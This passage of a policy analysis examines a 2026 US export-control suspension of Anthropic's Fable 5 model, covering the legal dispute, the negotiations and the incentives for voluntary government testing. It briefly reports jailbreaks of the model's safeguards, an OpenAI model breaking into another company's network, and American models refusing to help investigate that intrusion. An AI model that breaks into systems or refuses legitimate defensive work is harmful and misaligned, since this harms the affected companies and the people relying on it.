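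The letter applied inside the United States because of the "deemed exports" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there as shipping it to that person's home country. The letter therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers.

The law probably does not extend this far. Fable 5 users receive answers to their questions, but never the weights or the source code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Officials could reply that access makes distillation possible, but the *Harvard Law Review* essay points out that the deemed-export rule excludes compiled software even though people can reverse-engineer it. The regulation on military intelligence also covers a defined set of countries, while the letter covered foreigners of every nationality, including British hospital staff. A lawsuit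 filed on 23 June, a week before the controls ended, raised some of these arguments.

### Anthropic's objections and the government's reply

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. The company said that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter in support.

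Anthropic later tested the claim and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

Administration officials blamed the company's conduct. One told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that Anthropic had not taken a request to fix the flaw seriously enough. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said Amodei had declined to patch or withdraw the model. Officials also said Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the underlying model's full hacking ability, a much more serious claim than the one Anthropic tested. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that officials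 described the controls as a last resort after hours of requests. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything and said the first call gave no details.

Anthropic has the stronger technical argument, because outsiders can repeat its comparison with other models and the government has published no evidence for its claim. People who were not on those phone calls cannot determine who was being unreasonable.

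### How access returned

Senior engineers from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Over the following days, the company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

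The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The company published several of them on the day the controls ended. It promised to give designated government partners expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to assign technical staff to work with the testers, tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing. These terms are close to what a government evaluator would want, but they are still voluntary, and the "designated government partners" may not include the US center.

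### The US center's part

The center clearly took part after the order, but there is little sign that it caused the order. According to the official who spoke to Axios, the center and the NSA told Anthropic that its first changes weren't good enough, which led to more fixes. Anthropic gives a more flattering account, saying that the center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The accounts could both be true, since safeguards can be strong overall and still have one weakness that officials want fixed. The center has not published its own account.

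In July, members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that the department's assessments were the center's job. He did not say that the center had tested the jailbreak before the letter went out, or that it had recommended the order. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If that is right, officials suspended the model three days after clearing it and gave an investor's finding more weight than the government's own test.

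For about two weeks, the center still had leverage that voluntary agreements had never given it, because Anthropic couldn't sell its best model until government testers were satisfied. But other officials had created that leverage and could remove it, and the heads of several agencies made the final decision.

### Whether the threat encourages cooperation

An export order could make voluntary testing more attractive, because a developer that gives officials early access has less reason to fear a sudden suspension. It could also lead developers to hide bad results, because any result might be used to justify a suspension. Which effect is stronger depends on how cooperation changes the chance of a suspension.

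Suppose a developer that refuses all tests faces a 30% chance of suspension, and that a suspension lasts 18 days and costs a developer $20m a day, or $360m in total. The other figures come from the worked example and assume that no law is expected.

| Chance of suspension if the developer cooperates | Value of the change in risk | Most days of testing it will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $72m | 18.4 |
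| 30% | $0 | 4 |
| 40% | −$36m | None |

The last row shows how easily the incentive could disappear. A test is worth $20m to this developer, so it would do better to refuse if sharing results raised the chance of a suspension by even six percentage points.

Some later events support the hopeful reading. Anthropic offered more access than before, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary process. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that the risk of another shutdown could hinder the sale. The threat of such restrictions works like the threat of legislation, but it may be more credible because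 the department can act without a vote in Congress and, by Kessler's account, without sign-off from other agencies.

But Anthropic had also cooperated before the order. It says that the US government, the UK institute and others spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Developers could reasonably conclude that a clean test gives them no protection. Anthropic had warned loudly about what Mythos could do, and Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, said of the company's publicity, "They wrote the legal predicate themselves". Developers could also conclude from this that candour is dangerous.

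Outside testers may become more careful too. On launch day, Xander Davies of the UK institute wrote that his team had made substantial progress toward a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, after building a simpler one within hours. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported a belief that this post prompted the order. Later accounts point to Amazon instead. Even so, an evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill would not want the developer to blame a tester's post for its product being taken off the market.

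The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that rules that look arbitrary encourage gaming and selective compliance. In August, five U.S. senators warned that developers might delay releases or overcorrect, and that customers might turn to Chinese models. They noted that when an OpenAI model broke into another company's network, that company had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused to help.

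So far, developers have continued to disclose problems. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported serious hacking incidents in the weeks after the controls ended. But the victims were other companies, so the incidents were hard to hide. A developer could much more easily withhold a worrying result from a private test, because nobody outside the company would know about it.

The June order probably gave the government more access but made developers less candid. Officials could encourage candour without giving up the power to order suspensions. They could publish their criteria for suspensions and promise that developers who report a flaw themselves will normally get a fixed time to repair it. Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, reports that Kessler described the restrictions as a step toward objective standards for the whole government. Kessler also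 told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

### Countries that host few developers

Britain could not have issued an order like Lutnick's, because the companies and most of the machines that run their models are in the United States. The British MP Tom Tugendhat said the order cut off access for dozens of British hospitals and companies overnight. It made no exception for allies, so its terms also covered the UK institute's foreign testers, who had worked on Fable 5's safeguards before launch. A spokesman for the European Commission said such measures should not discriminate against partners.

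A government outside the United States controls its own purchasing, but its business is worth even less to a developer than Washington's. If a developer refuses a test and the government stops buying its models, the country's hospitals and schools may lose more than the developer does. The threat would be stronger if Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia and the EU's members agreed to buy only from developers that gave one of their evaluators early access. They would have to accept each other's tests and keep to the agreement even when one of them urgently wanted a new model.

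A few countries have their own export controls that matter to AI. The Netherlands can refuse to license exports of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. But a refusal would hurt chip factories first and AI developers much later, and it would provoke the United States over something as minor as a delayed test.

A buyer also has more bargaining power when it can turn to another supplier. After the June order, French politicians urged Europeans to support Mistral, a Paris developer that Washington can't switch off in the same way. If Mistral's models were good enough for most public services, a European government could do without an American developer that refused a test. It could also require a developer at home to give its evaluator access. For now, a threat to stop buying the best American models is hard to believe because the replacements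 would be weaker.
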